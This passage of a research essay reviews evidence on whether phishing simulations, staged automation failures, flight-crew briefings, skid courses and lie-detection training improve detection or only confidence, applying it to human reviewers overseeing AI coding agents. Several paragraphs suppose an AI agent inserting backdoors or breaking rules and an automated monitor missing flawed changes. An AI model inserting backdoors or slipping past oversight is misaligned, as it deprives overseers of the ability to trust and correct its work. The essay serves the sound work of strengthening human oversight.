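At San Diego, the choice of lure affected how many people clicked far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Even on the similar theme of enrolling for benefits, only 7.6% clicked. A security team that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report that failures had fallen from 31% to 2%, even if nobody had learned anything.

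To deal with this problem, Steves, Greene and Theofanos developed the Phish Scale at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and proposed it in *Categorizing human phishing difficulty* (2020). Dawkins and Jacobs later wrote the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (2023) for organisations that want to use the scale.

The scale covers both the cues that could give the message away, such as spelling mistakes or a strange sender address, and the premise, meaning how well the story fits the recipients' work. Help Net Security's *Phish Scale* explains that trainers rate five elements of the premise on a five-point scale and use the overall score to class the exercise as low, medium or high difficulty. The premise rating depends on the audience. A fake invoice may look odd to a nurse but routine to an accounts clerk, so the same email can be a harder test in one department than in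 another.

NIST warns that a low click rate may only mean that the emails were too easy, had little to do with the recipients' work or resembled an earlier exercise. AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, quotes NIST's advice that such data "can create a false sense of security" if analysts ignore how difficult the emails were. NIST uses the phrase for an employer's belief about its staff, whereas Lain and colleagues used it for employees' belief about their company. NIST's warning is sensible, but it is not a measurement of what managers conclude from click rates.

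A difficulty rating makes two phishing campaigns easier to compare. Even with that rating, a click rate doesn't measure how often employees detect real attacks, which also depends on the mix of attacks they receive.

### Employees who did not click

Most research on phishing drills follows the people who fail, because they receive the training. The university data also include people who passed. Employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people.

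By the same figures, an employee whose result on the first email is unknown has about an 11% chance of clicking on the next. That estimate rises to 20% if the employee clicked on the first email, but falls only to about 9% if they passed. An employee who becomes much more confident after one pass is therefore overreacting, at least if the next test is of ordinary difficulty.

Longer clean records were not very reassuring either. At San Diego, 9.7% of employees failed in the first month, and 56% had failed at least once by the eighth. Hundreds of people avoided seven simulated emails and then clicked on the eighth. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given lure, about 65% would have failed at least once. The actual figure is lower because some people were more careful than others, but the gap is modest. Even if every unopened email counts as a success, seven passes in a row are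 compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%, by the calculation used earlier for twenty catches (0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65).

Nobody asked these employees how confident they were after passing several tests in a row. Lain and colleagues did interview five people who had never failed in the 2024 study, but five volunteers are too few to show how never failing affects confidence.

Feedback on reported emails in the 15-month trial was the closest thing to telling people that they had passed. Participants could report a suspicious email with a button. A random half always learned whether the email was malicious, while the others heard back only when it was harmless. Employees who learned they were right went on to report more emails.

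Although employees were randomly assigned, the groups compared also depended on what they had reported. Employees counted as having received positive feedback only if they had reported at least one simulated or malicious email, and those who had reported only harmless emails went into the comparison group. Some of the extra reports may therefore reflect differences between the people in each group. The analysis counted only reports, so it provides no evidence about employees' skill or confidence.

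### Confidence and accuracy in the same people

Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) applied signal detection theory to phishing in *Quantifying phishing susceptibility for detection and behavior decisions*, using an online task with both phishing and genuine emails. Canfield has suggested that embedded training probably makes people more cautious (a shift in criterion) without always making them better at telling phishing from genuine mail (a higher d').

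Missouri S&T's *Research shows people are overconfident about identifying phishing emails* describes an analysis the three researchers published in 2019 of how well people know their own ability. They used answers from 250 people, some crowdworkers and the rest members of a panel that let researchers monitor their home computers. Each person judged 38 emails, half of them phishing, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Average confidence was 85% and average accuracy was 67%, so participants were overconfident by an average of 18 percentage points.

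The problem was worse for phishing emails than for genuine ones. When people were 90–99% confident about a phishing email, they had identified it correctly only 56% of the time. The researchers scored each person's calibration with a standard formula:

calibration score = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

Here N is the number of emails, nₖ is the number that the person judged with a given level of confidence, fₖ is their average confidence at that level and oₖ is the share they got right. A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. If someone is 95% confident about a group of emails but judges 56% of them correctly, the squared gap for that group is about 0.15. The average score was 0.18 for phishing emails and 0.09 for genuine ones.

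People also failed to notice when a phishing email was hard to detect. The easiest emails fooled about 15% of participants and the hardest fooled about 85%, yet average confidence stayed between 80% and 90% for every email. This matters for drills because an employee who passes an easy test needs to recognise that a harder attack calls for less confidence. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* (Kleitman, Law and Kay, 2018) also tested people on a mix of phishing and genuine emails, and found only a weak correlation between confidence and accuracy.

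Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis suspect one-sided feedback is the cause. People usually learn from later replies that a genuine email was genuine, but they may never find out that they fell for a phishing email.

The experiment measured both confidence and detection, but it doesn't show that drills caused the overconfidence. All participants saw a short training cartoon first, so there was no untrained group for comparison. They also knew they were looking for phishing, and half of the emails were fake, whereas very few are in a normal inbox. Participants rated their confidence about individual emails, not about their general ability to detect attacks.

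The researchers were able to check 93 participants' home computers and found malicious files on 84 of them. Participants whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones were somewhat less likely to have such files (r = −0.27), but this result is fragile because only nine computers were clean.

Greater confidence is not always harmful. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, notes that people who believe they can protect themselves are more motivated to do so, but that overconfidence can lead people to pay less attention to an email.

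### The case for simulations

Phishing training has looked more effective in laboratory studies than in field trials. Ho and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that embedded training helped volunteers identify phishing in several role-playing experiments, and that the volunteers remembered the lessons for at least several days. Participants in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas most people at San Diego left within seconds, so the laboratory results may show what training can do when people take it. Gains from general security courses also fade. In some studies, quiz scores after four or five months were no better than before the training.

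A stronger defence is that an organisation doesn't need every employee to spot an attack. In the 15-month trial, about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery and 30–40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if attackers sent the same email to 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The security team could then block the email for everyone else.

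The method also worked on real attacks. In the last five months of the trial, employees made 918 reports of real phishing. The company searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. This is rare evidence of detection in the field, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unreported. Of 7,191 reported emails that were not simulations, 3,531 were harmless, though an automated filter did most of the sorting.

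It is less clear that the simulations led employees to report real suspicious emails. Another 6,300 employees who had the reporting button but were not part of the experiment reported about 0.65 emails each. Participants reported only about 0.23 each, excluding simulated ones. This comparison gives no sign that simulations encouraged real reports, but it doesn't show that they discouraged them either, because the groups may have differed in their jobs or in how much phishing they received.

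This kind of collective detection would also help AI oversight less. Phishing campaigns send similar emails to many people, so one alert reader can protect the rest, but a flawed code change may have only one or two reviewers.

### Staff trust and willingness to report

Employers who run phishing simulations deceive their own staff, and some employees resent it. Lain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the exercises strained relations between employees and management. In the 15-month trial, an email impersonating the chief executive caused so much confusion that the company cancelled that part of the experiment.

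Their 2024 interviews were more favourable. Most of the 25 volunteers thought the exercises were a good idea, and several were relieved to have made their mistake in a test rather than a real attack. A minority were annoyed, and some objected to mandatory training because of their workload. The company had run simulations for years, so staff were used to them, and people who strongly disliked the practice may have been less willing to be interviewed.

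Ho and colleagues list other harms reported in earlier research, including stress, fatigue from constant warnings and a drop in perceived efficacy, which is people's belief that they can deal with the threat. This drop conflicts with the idea that drills make people overconfident. It makes sense for employees who fail, since failing suggests they are worse at spotting phishing than they thought. The same campaign could make them less confident and those who pass more confident, and a survey that averaged the two groups might find no change.

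The damage to trust has not clearly reduced reporting. Lain and colleagues found that employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. At the university, falling for one simulated email raised the chance of reporting the next by about 0.8 percentage points, from a low base. Lain and colleagues also had a company offer some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email. Those employees reported no more than the control group, and several interviewees said reporting was simply part of their job.

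## Automation failures staged during operator training

Phishing simulations test people against an outside attacker. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's code has a different problem, because the agent is usually right and the engineer may gradually stop checking its work. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this problem in the laboratory by giving people an automated aid, letting it fail during training, and recording how carefully people checked it afterwards. Their experiments are the main evidence that staged failures can make people more careful.

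### A simulated life-support system

Participants in Berlin supervised AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within safe limits by itself. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists the steps for dealing with the fault. The participant then chooses a repair from a menu, and a correct repair takes 60 seconds.

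Participants can also check the diagnosis themselves. The tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings stay hidden until someone clicks on them, and each disappears after ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers know which readings a person opened before accepting a diagnosis. Participants also have to record a reading every minute and click on an icon that appears at random. These tasks matter because, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

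Participants make an omission error if they overlook a fault that the aid missed, and a commission error if they order the repair for a wrong diagnosis.

To score checking, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needs in order to confirm each diagnosis:

verification score = needed readings that the person opened ÷ all needed readings

Someone who opens three of the four readings needed to check the aid's diagnosis scores 0.75, and someone who accepts the diagnosis unchecked scores zero. In the later version of the task, simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two trial adjustments to the system. No readings are required when the aid reports no fault, so for those periods the researchers counted clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault.

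The score compares people's checking with a complete check, which may be more than the aid's reliability warrants. If the aid is rarely wrong, skipping a reading can be a sensible use of time. A low score therefore shows that someone checked less, but not that they were complacent in the strict sense.

### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

The Berlin group's first training experiment, with 24 participants, compared people who experienced wrong diagnoses during training with people who were only told that the aid could fail. According to the summary in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), those who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look at the system more often during quiet periods. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that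 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to measure precisely how much the training reduced this error.

Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, with missed alarms instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. All the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

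In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. The experimenters asked the second group to write down every fault and gave them feedback on their detection after each 20-minute unit, so nobody could overlook the failures.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. During the quiet periods before the first nine faults, students who had experienced missed alarms clicked on 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning.

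The difference in detection was much larger. When the aid missed its first fault, eight of the ten students who had only been warned (80%) failed to notice in time, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced missed alarms (18%). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, since two errors among eleven people are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

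The difference had nearly vanished by the second missed alarm, which 22% of the warned-only students and 18% of the others failed to notice. The warned-only students seem to have learned about as much from one unexpected failure during the test as the others had learned from the training. The staged failures therefore helped mainly at the first real failure, which could still matter a lot because that failure may be the one that does the damage. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014), which used another simulated process-control task, participants also diagnosed and managed a fault significantly worse when the aid first failed.

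An unnoticed fault in AutoCAMS soon pushes the oxygen or pressure out of range, but a missed backdoor can stay hidden, so an engineer reviewing code might not learn the same lesson from a real failure.

### The limits of transfer between failures

Missed alarms in training had no detectable effect on how the students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers from each group.

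The comparison of commission errors is imperfect because the warned-only students had by then also experienced two missed alarms in the test. But this makes the high error rate more striking, since about three-quarters of the students accepted the aid's wrong advice even though all of them had recent evidence that it could fail. The checking scores are a fairer comparison because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid failed in the test. They show no difference either, although a study of 23 people could easily miss a moderate one.

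The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who followed it had opened 49%. The two groups did not differ in how much they clicked during quiet periods. People who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other, so a test for one would do little to predict the other.

Bahner and colleagues regard this narrowness as partly a good thing. Students who had seen the aid miss alarms but never give a wrong diagnosis had reason to doubt only its alarms, so distrusting everything about it would have been less accurate. Earlier work by other researchers had found distrust spreading in that way. Bahner and colleagues advise staging failures of every function that people rely on.

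A drill on one function of an AI system may leave its human overseers unprepared for failures of another. For example, an automated monitor might flag suspicious code changes and explain what is wrong with them. If security staff planted flawed changes that the monitor failed to flag, engineers might learn to read unflagged changes more closely but could still accept a wrong explanation of a flagged change without checking it.

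The Berlin figures show how far a score could mislead. After training, the students caught about 82% of faults at the first missed alarm, but only about 26% of students caught the wrong diagnosis. If real failures were evenly split between the two kinds, the field detection rate would be:

0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 26% = 54%

A drill with only missed alarms would overstate this by 28 points. The figures come from a tiny sample, but the problem would remain with better data. An engineer told that they passed such a drill has learned something about how they handle missed alarms, but may well take the result as a measure of their checking in general.

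### Readings that people opened but did not take in

The verification score is valid only if people take in the readings they open. Manzey and colleagues tested whether they do in two further experiments. In the first, 14 of 56 engineering students worked by hand, and the other 42 had one of three versions of the aid, which each automated a different amount of the work.

Participants with an aid checked it conscientiously, opening 93.5% of the strictly necessary readings. (This figure isn't comparable to the 60% in the missed-alarm experiment, which counted a broader set of relevant readings.) Over time they opened fewer of the merely useful readings but kept opening the necessary ones, which looks more like efficient checking than growing carelessness.

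After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students using the aid followed it, although 13 of the 14 working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

The timing of the clicks suggests why. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it kept their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people keep doing the checks but stop paying attention to what they find.

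Organisations that monitor how carefully their overseers work can't tell from activity logs alone how much those overseers take in. An engineer may open every file in a change and spend a normal amount of time on it, yet take in very little. A drill with a planted error tests for this.

### Trust after a failure

The other experiment, with 88 engineering students, examined how trust and checking develop after a failure. Manzey and colleagues expected that each correct diagnosis would raise trust and make checking seem less necessary, and that skipping checks would have no bad consequences as long as nothing went wrong. They expected a failure to lower trust more than a correct diagnosis would raise it.

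The experiment had four groups of 22 students, assigned at random. Two groups received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start, and the other two did not. Within each pair, one group then saw five correct diagnoses and the other saw 20 before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that only students who passed a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding took part, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the errors.

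Before each half-hour block, students in the two longer groups rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust dropped sharply after an early wrong diagnosis and was still low after five correct ones. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the failure. Trust among students who had seen no failure rose over the same period, then fell to slightly below its starting level when the aid gave them a wrong diagnosis.

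Students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this difference lasted throughout the session even as their trust in the aid recovered. A manager who surveyed only their trust might have concluded that the lesson was wearing off, although their checking showed no such decline.

Of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure, 2 (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (about 20%). The difference is only just statistically significant on an exact test. Manzey and colleagues do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so some of the improvement could have come from students being more willing to overrule the aid. But the students who had experienced an early failure also checked more thoroughly, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was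 a real gain in detection.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one. Five of the 44 students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed it, compared with six of the 44 who had seen five. Two of the students who had experienced an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, both after the longer run, but two people are too few to show that the early failure's protection was fading.

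Twenty correct diagnoses in two hours is also a short record of reliability. An engineer might approve thousands of sound changes before seeing a bad one, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years outside the laboratory. In the phishing trials, which lasted for months, training had much weaker benefits, and in some it had none.

The students also had no reason to think that anyone had planted the failures. They assumed the aid had made a mistake, so it was reasonable to trust it less and check it more. Engineers who learn after a drill that a colleague planted the backdoor get no such evidence about their AI agent. The Berlin results therefore apply most directly to drills that expose real weaknesses of the system, such as those using real cases that an AI monitor missed. A drill with an invented flaw can still show engineers what to look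 for, but it might not make them as lastingly cautious.

### Warnings given to student flight crews

About a decade earlier, psychologists in the United States had tried to reduce the same errors through instruction alone. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated monitor alerted them when a gauge or a map position needed a response. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

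In an experiment with 80 students, those who normally relied on an automated monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those who had never had a monitor missed an average of 0.18. The students with a monitor underestimated its reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can evidently doubt a machine and still rely on it, so a drill that lowers trust may not change behaviour.

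In the crew experiment, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs. One group was told that they could verify the monitor's instructions, and another was told that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

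Explaining the errors to students reduced only commission errors. Students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could. None of the training affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither a second crew member nor the on-screen reminder affected either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the crew experiment in a journal. At least one published summary of the crew research reverses the result, with omission errors falling, but the averages in Skitka's report clearly contradict it.

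Even the best-informed students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The experiment tested the effect of explaining the errors, not of practising with them, so it provides little evidence about drills. It suggests that the briefing before a drill should explain how people go wrong, because telling students to check everything had no clear benefit.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

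The Berlin results seem to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Yet Manzey wrote that review with Raja Parasuraman while working on these experiments. Two years later, he and his colleagues suggested letting people experience failures when training them to work with automated aids.

Much of the disagreement over whether training prevents errors disappears if "prevent" means "eliminate". Errors became less common in several of these experiments, but some people kept making them after every kind of training. In the missed-alarm experiment, 18% of the trained students still overlooked the first missed alarm.

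The form of training also matters. All of the Berlin students heard the warning that the aid could fail, including those who later missed most of the unannounced faults. The warning was not enough, but experiencing a failure helped. A review that groups lectures, orders to verify and staged failures as "training" could reach a gloomier conclusion than staged failures alone would justify.

Experience of missed alarms reduced omission errors in Berlin, while instruction reduced only commission errors in the crew experiment. This difference is harder to explain. Perhaps a wrong instruction on the screen gives people something to check, and a warning can remind them to check it. When the monitor misses an event, nothing on the screen prompts them to look for it, so they need a habit of looking, which experience may build better than advice. The tasks also differed, in that a gauge in the flying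 task returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas a fault in the life-support system got worse until someone dealt with it. The missed-alarm experiment compared experience only with a warning and an order to cross-check. None of these experiments compared experience with the fuller explanation of both errors that helped the student crews.

Neither line of research involved failures as rare as those AI reviewers face. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid missed a fifth of the faults in training and then failed on three of the 14 in the test. Someone who has seen an aid fail that often should check it often. If the aid failed once in a thousand cases, the same person might reasonably check far less, and nobody knows how much of the training benefit would remain.

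### Confidence in one's own checking

These experiments measured detection well, but none asked participants how likely they thought they were to catch a failure. Bahner and colleagues relied entirely on the software's logs. Manzey and colleagues asked students how much they trusted the aid and the rest of the system, but not how much they trusted themselves. The students who experienced an early failure may have both become better at catching wrong diagnoses and overestimated their improvement.

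The experiments also compared people who had experienced staged failures with people who had not. Neither the missed-alarm experiment nor the 88-student experiment gives separate results for trainees who caught the staged failure and those who missed it. Students who missed it have learned that they can be fooled, while those who caught it may conclude that their usual way of checking is good enough.

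The memory questions in the 88-student experiment came closest to testing what people believed about their own checking. Immediately after the final wrong diagnosis, the researchers asked the students what they had looked at and what it had shown. Of the 11 who had followed the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was much too low. These three could have said in good faith that they had checked the diagnosis.

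After Skitka's 80-student experiment, the students rated how difficult they had found the task. Skitka analysed the answers of 39 students who had worked with a monitor. Those who found the task less difficult tended to follow more of the monitor's wrong instructions. They may have been overconfident, or they may have found the task easy because they let the monitor do the work.

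## Courses that raised drivers' and interrogators' confidence more than their skill

The Berlin experiments recorded how often trainees caught failures, but not how often they expected to. Researchers who study driver training and lie detection have more often measured both performance and confidence, and several compared the two after a course. These courses used lessons rather than staged drills.

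### Half an hour on a simulated slippery road

Gregersen (1996), in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups at a practice area in Stockholm. Each group had a 30-minute lesson on braking and avoiding an obstacle, in a car with equipment that imitated a slippery road. The lesson was meant to make the "skill" group as good as possible at the manoeuvre, and to show the "insight" group that their ability to brake and swerve in an emergency might be limited and unpredictable. A week later, Gregersen measured the drivers' estimated and actual skill.

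The skill group rated their own driving higher than the insight group rated theirs, but the test found no difference in how well the two groups drove. With 53 people, the test could have missed a modest difference.

It is less clear which lesson produced the gap, because every learner had a lesson and nobody knows how highly they would have rated themselves without one. The skill lesson may have raised confidence, or the insight lesson may have lowered it. Drivers tend to rate their own skill highly anyway. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Young Novice Drivers* (White, Titchener and Cunningham, 2011) cites an early study in which 93% of American and 69% of Swedish participants rated themselves more skilful than the average driver. If Gregersen's learners arrived with similar opinions, the skill lesson may have left those opinions unchanged.

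This result may arise because people mistake success in practice for general ability. A learner who has just steered round an obstacle on a track has good evidence that they can do it that afternoon, with an instructor present and a skid expected. A real skid comes without warning, perhaps two winters later. The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014), a position paper against such courses, adds that drivers soon lose skills they rarely use but still believe they have them. Someone who took a skid course may then set off on a dark, snowy evening when an untrained driver would stay at home.

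An engineer who finds three planted backdoors in a workshop could likewise take that success for a general ability to spot them.

### Accidents after compulsory skid courses

Several Nordic countries once made new drivers take skid courses, which let researchers study accidents on real roads. Norwegian training had two phases, both with courses on slippery surfaces and on driving in the dark. Glad (1988), in *Phase 2 in the Driver Education*, found that the first-phase courses had no effect on accident risk. In the second phase, the slippery-surface course raised men's risk for a couple of years, while the dark-driving course lowered it. Neither affected women's risk.

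The dark-driving result counts against the view that extra practice generally makes drivers reckless. Perhaps driving in the dark shows people how little they can see, whereas practising skids makes them feel in control. This is a guess, because Glad's results concern accidents, not what the drivers believed.

Finland made a skid course compulsory in 1990. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply a decrease in safety* reports a survey sent to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed in 1989 and half in 1990, after the change. About three-quarters replied. The course had no effect on accidents on slippery roads, for men or for women. In a separate survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident of their skills and less afraid of driving in slippery conditions.

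Confidence rose and accidents did not fall, but this doesn't prove that the drivers were overconfident. People who are less afraid of ice may drive on it more often, in which case an unchanged number of accidents could hide a real gain in skill. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV similarly reports, in *What is the effect of skid courses*, that courses about preventing skids do not seem to harm safety but leave drivers less inclined to avoid slippery roads. The Finnish researchers argue that high confidence need not be dangerous, since it matters more how drivers use their skills and for what purpose.

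The Finnish study also had weaknesses. It compared people licensed in different years, so a milder winter could have affected the result. Drivers reported their own accidents, and nobody tested their skill.

Other evidence looks worse for the courses. The International Road Federation cites a meta-analysis by Elvik and colleagues of six studies of training in special skills, such as skid recovery and emergency swerving. Crash rates were higher after every type of programme, by 12% for car drivers and 45% for ambulance drivers. Each figure is based on very few studies, because the six covered several kinds of driver. The Federation also mentions an adverse effect in Finland, which conflicts with the survey of 41,000 drivers. SWOV concludes more cautiously, in *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition*, that compulsory courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either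 had no effect on crash risk or increased it.

Short skid courses probably did not make new drivers safer. It is less certain that they caused accidents, and the idea that they did so through overconfidence is mostly an inference from studies like Gregersen's. One later Norwegian study, Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008), looked at both accidents and confidence. It followed 169 driving-school students in a project on an anti-skid course adapted to different types of driver, and found no significant effect on either. With so few students, only a very large change in accidents would have shown up.

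### Framing, or the experience of failing

Gregersen's two groups both practised for half an hour, but one came away with a lower opinion of itself than the other, so practice alone can't explain the gap. The instructor presented the exercise to one group as a skill to master and to the other as a lesson in the driver's limits, but this framing may not be the only cause. White and colleagues describe the insight group as having received skill training plus a difficult task that involved avoiding an obstacle. If so, the groups differed in what they experienced as well as in what they were told, and failing to avoid the obstacle could itself have lowered drivers' confidence.

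A small New Zealand experiment also suggests that practice does not always raise confidence. In *Effects of higher-order driving skill training on young, inexperienced drivers' on-road driving*, Isler, Starkey and Sheppard (2011) randomly assigned 36 drivers with an average age of 16 to three equal groups. One group spent five days on vehicle handling, another spent five days on "higher-order" skills such as perception and insight, and the third had no training. Professional assessors rated everyone's driving on the road before and after. Both trained groups drove better overall. The higher-order group also became better at spotting hazards and less confident. The handling group's confidence did not change significantly.

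The handling group improved without becoming more confident, contrary to the usual account of skills training. The group had only 12 members, so a moderate rise in confidence could have gone undetected. Their five days of training also lasted far longer than Gregersen's half hour, and may have given them time to make some mistakes.

Horrey and colleagues, in a paper quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving in Rain, Sleet, or Snow*, suggest that letting drivers experience their own limitations directly could offset some of their overconfidence. White and colleagues tested an inexpensive version of this idea on 242 drivers aged 17 to 25. One group did a difficult computer task that involved spotting hazards in 20 video clips, then answered questions comparing their skill, safety and accident risk with those of other young drivers. A second group answered the same questions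 after hearing that a driving simulator would check their answers, and a third just answered them.

Neither treatment had an overall effect, immediately or three months later. Among the more experienced men, those who had done the hazard task were more optimistic about their accident risk than those who had not. But this compared only 17 men with 11 and was one of many comparisons the researchers made, so the difference may well be chance. The overall result is more informative, and it shows that a hard exercise doesn't automatically make people humble, perhaps because watching difficult clips is less convincing than losing control of a car.

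Instructors may also misjudge how trainees understand a course. *Skid training*, a Swedish study of course content, found that instructors thought they were mostly teaching insight, while their trainees thought the courses were mostly about skill. Similarly, a security team could present a drill as a lesson in how easily reviewers miss things, but engineers who caught the planted backdoor might remember it as a test they passed.

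None of these experiments kept the exercise the same and changed only the instructor's description of it. Their results fit the view that what happens to people during an exercise matters more than how the instructor introduces it, but I would not call that a firm finding.

### Students trained to spot lies

Police interrogators often have to decide early whether a suspect who denies a crime is lying. Untrained people are bad at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people, who were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

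Kassin and Fong (1999), in *I'm Innocent!*, tested whether training helps people judge who is telling the truth. Sixteen participants either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting or breaking into a computer, or did something similar but innocent. All had an incentive to deny the crime under interrogation. Forty observers then watched the videotaped interrogations and judged who was telling the truth. Some had first learned to analyse verbal and nonverbal signs of deception, and the others had no training.

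The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones. They were also more confident, and they gave more reasons for their judgements.

The training came from the Reid technique, an interrogation method whose manual lists signs for investigators to look for, such as averted eyes, a hand over the mouth or unnatural shifts of posture. Research has not found these to be reliable signs of lying. Innocent people fidget too, especially when someone accuses them of a crime. An observer looking for these signs will find a few on almost any tape, and each will seem like evidence of lying. This would explain why the trained observers had more reasons for their judgements and more confidence in them, but were less accurate.

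Gregersen's learners practised a skid-handling method that works, but they may have overestimated how well they could use it. Kassin and Fong's observers had a different problem, because the method they learned doesn't work and applying it more skilfully would not have helped.

### More suspicion without better judgement

Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, added 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario to the comparison. Each watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime, and rated their confidence in every verdict from 1 to 10. The investigators were no better than students at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, but they were more confident than either trained or untrained students. Training and experience made people readier to judge a suspect deceitful (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms) but did not change their sensitivity, meaning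 their ability to tell the two groups apart.

The 20 trained and 20 untrained students in this comparison were probably Kassin and Fong's original observers. If so, the two studies provide only one test of the training. The investigators also differed from the students in age, career and much else, so their confidence may have come from the job or from the sort of person who chooses it.

Bond and DePaulo's averages show how little such a change in readiness can affect accuracy. Untrained people correctly identified 47% of lies and wrongly called 39% of truths lies. Treating those averages as one person's results gives:

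d' = z(47%) − z(39%) = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

The judge's d' of 0.20 is far below the 2.12 of Ana, the code reviewer in the earlier example. Suppose a course makes the judge suspicious enough to disbelieve 60% of truthful people but leaves their d' unchanged. They would catch about 68% of liars, but if half of the suspects are lying, they would still be right 54% of the time. A drill that counted only catches would record an improvement from 47% to 68%, and it would be understandable if the judge felt more capable.

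Correcting excess suspicion doesn't necessarily correct overconfidence. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) asked students and investigators to judge whether confessions were true or false, and again the investigators were more confident and more inclined to believe the suspects were guilty. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that exactly half of the confessions were true. The investigators' bias towards guilt disappeared, but they became neither more accurate nor less confident. By analogy, telling engineers how rare real backdoors are might reduce their false alarms but still leave them too sure that they can recognise one.

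Other lie-detection courses have done better. Matsumoto (2012), in an article that a training company hosts on its website, describes a meta-analysis of 11 training studies that found a modest benefit overall. In most of those studies, the training lasted less than an hour or taught unproven signs. A later review of nine more studies, often with more precise techniques, found much larger gains. Kassin and Fong's result therefore shows the risk of teaching bad cues, but it is a poor guide to what a good course could achieve. The gains Matsumoto describes are in accuracy, so they don't show whether trainees' confidence rose by more or less than it should have.

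*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) gives two possible explanations for why people are poor at detecting lies. They may rely on the wrong signs, which training could correct, or liars may behave very much like honest people. In the second case, even a course that taught only valid signs would leave people with weak evidence, which would limit how much any training could help.

### Differences from a drill for AI overseers

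An engineer reviewing code can usually check a suspicion more easily than someone watching an interrogation. The engineer can run the change, trace where it sends data and ask a colleague to look, and these checks often settle the question. Teaching reviewers what backdoors look like could therefore improve detection, unlike teaching interrogators to watch for averted eyes. The risk of overconfidence is greater when checking is difficult, for example when a reviewer has to judge from an AI agent's own explanation whether it broke a rule by accident.

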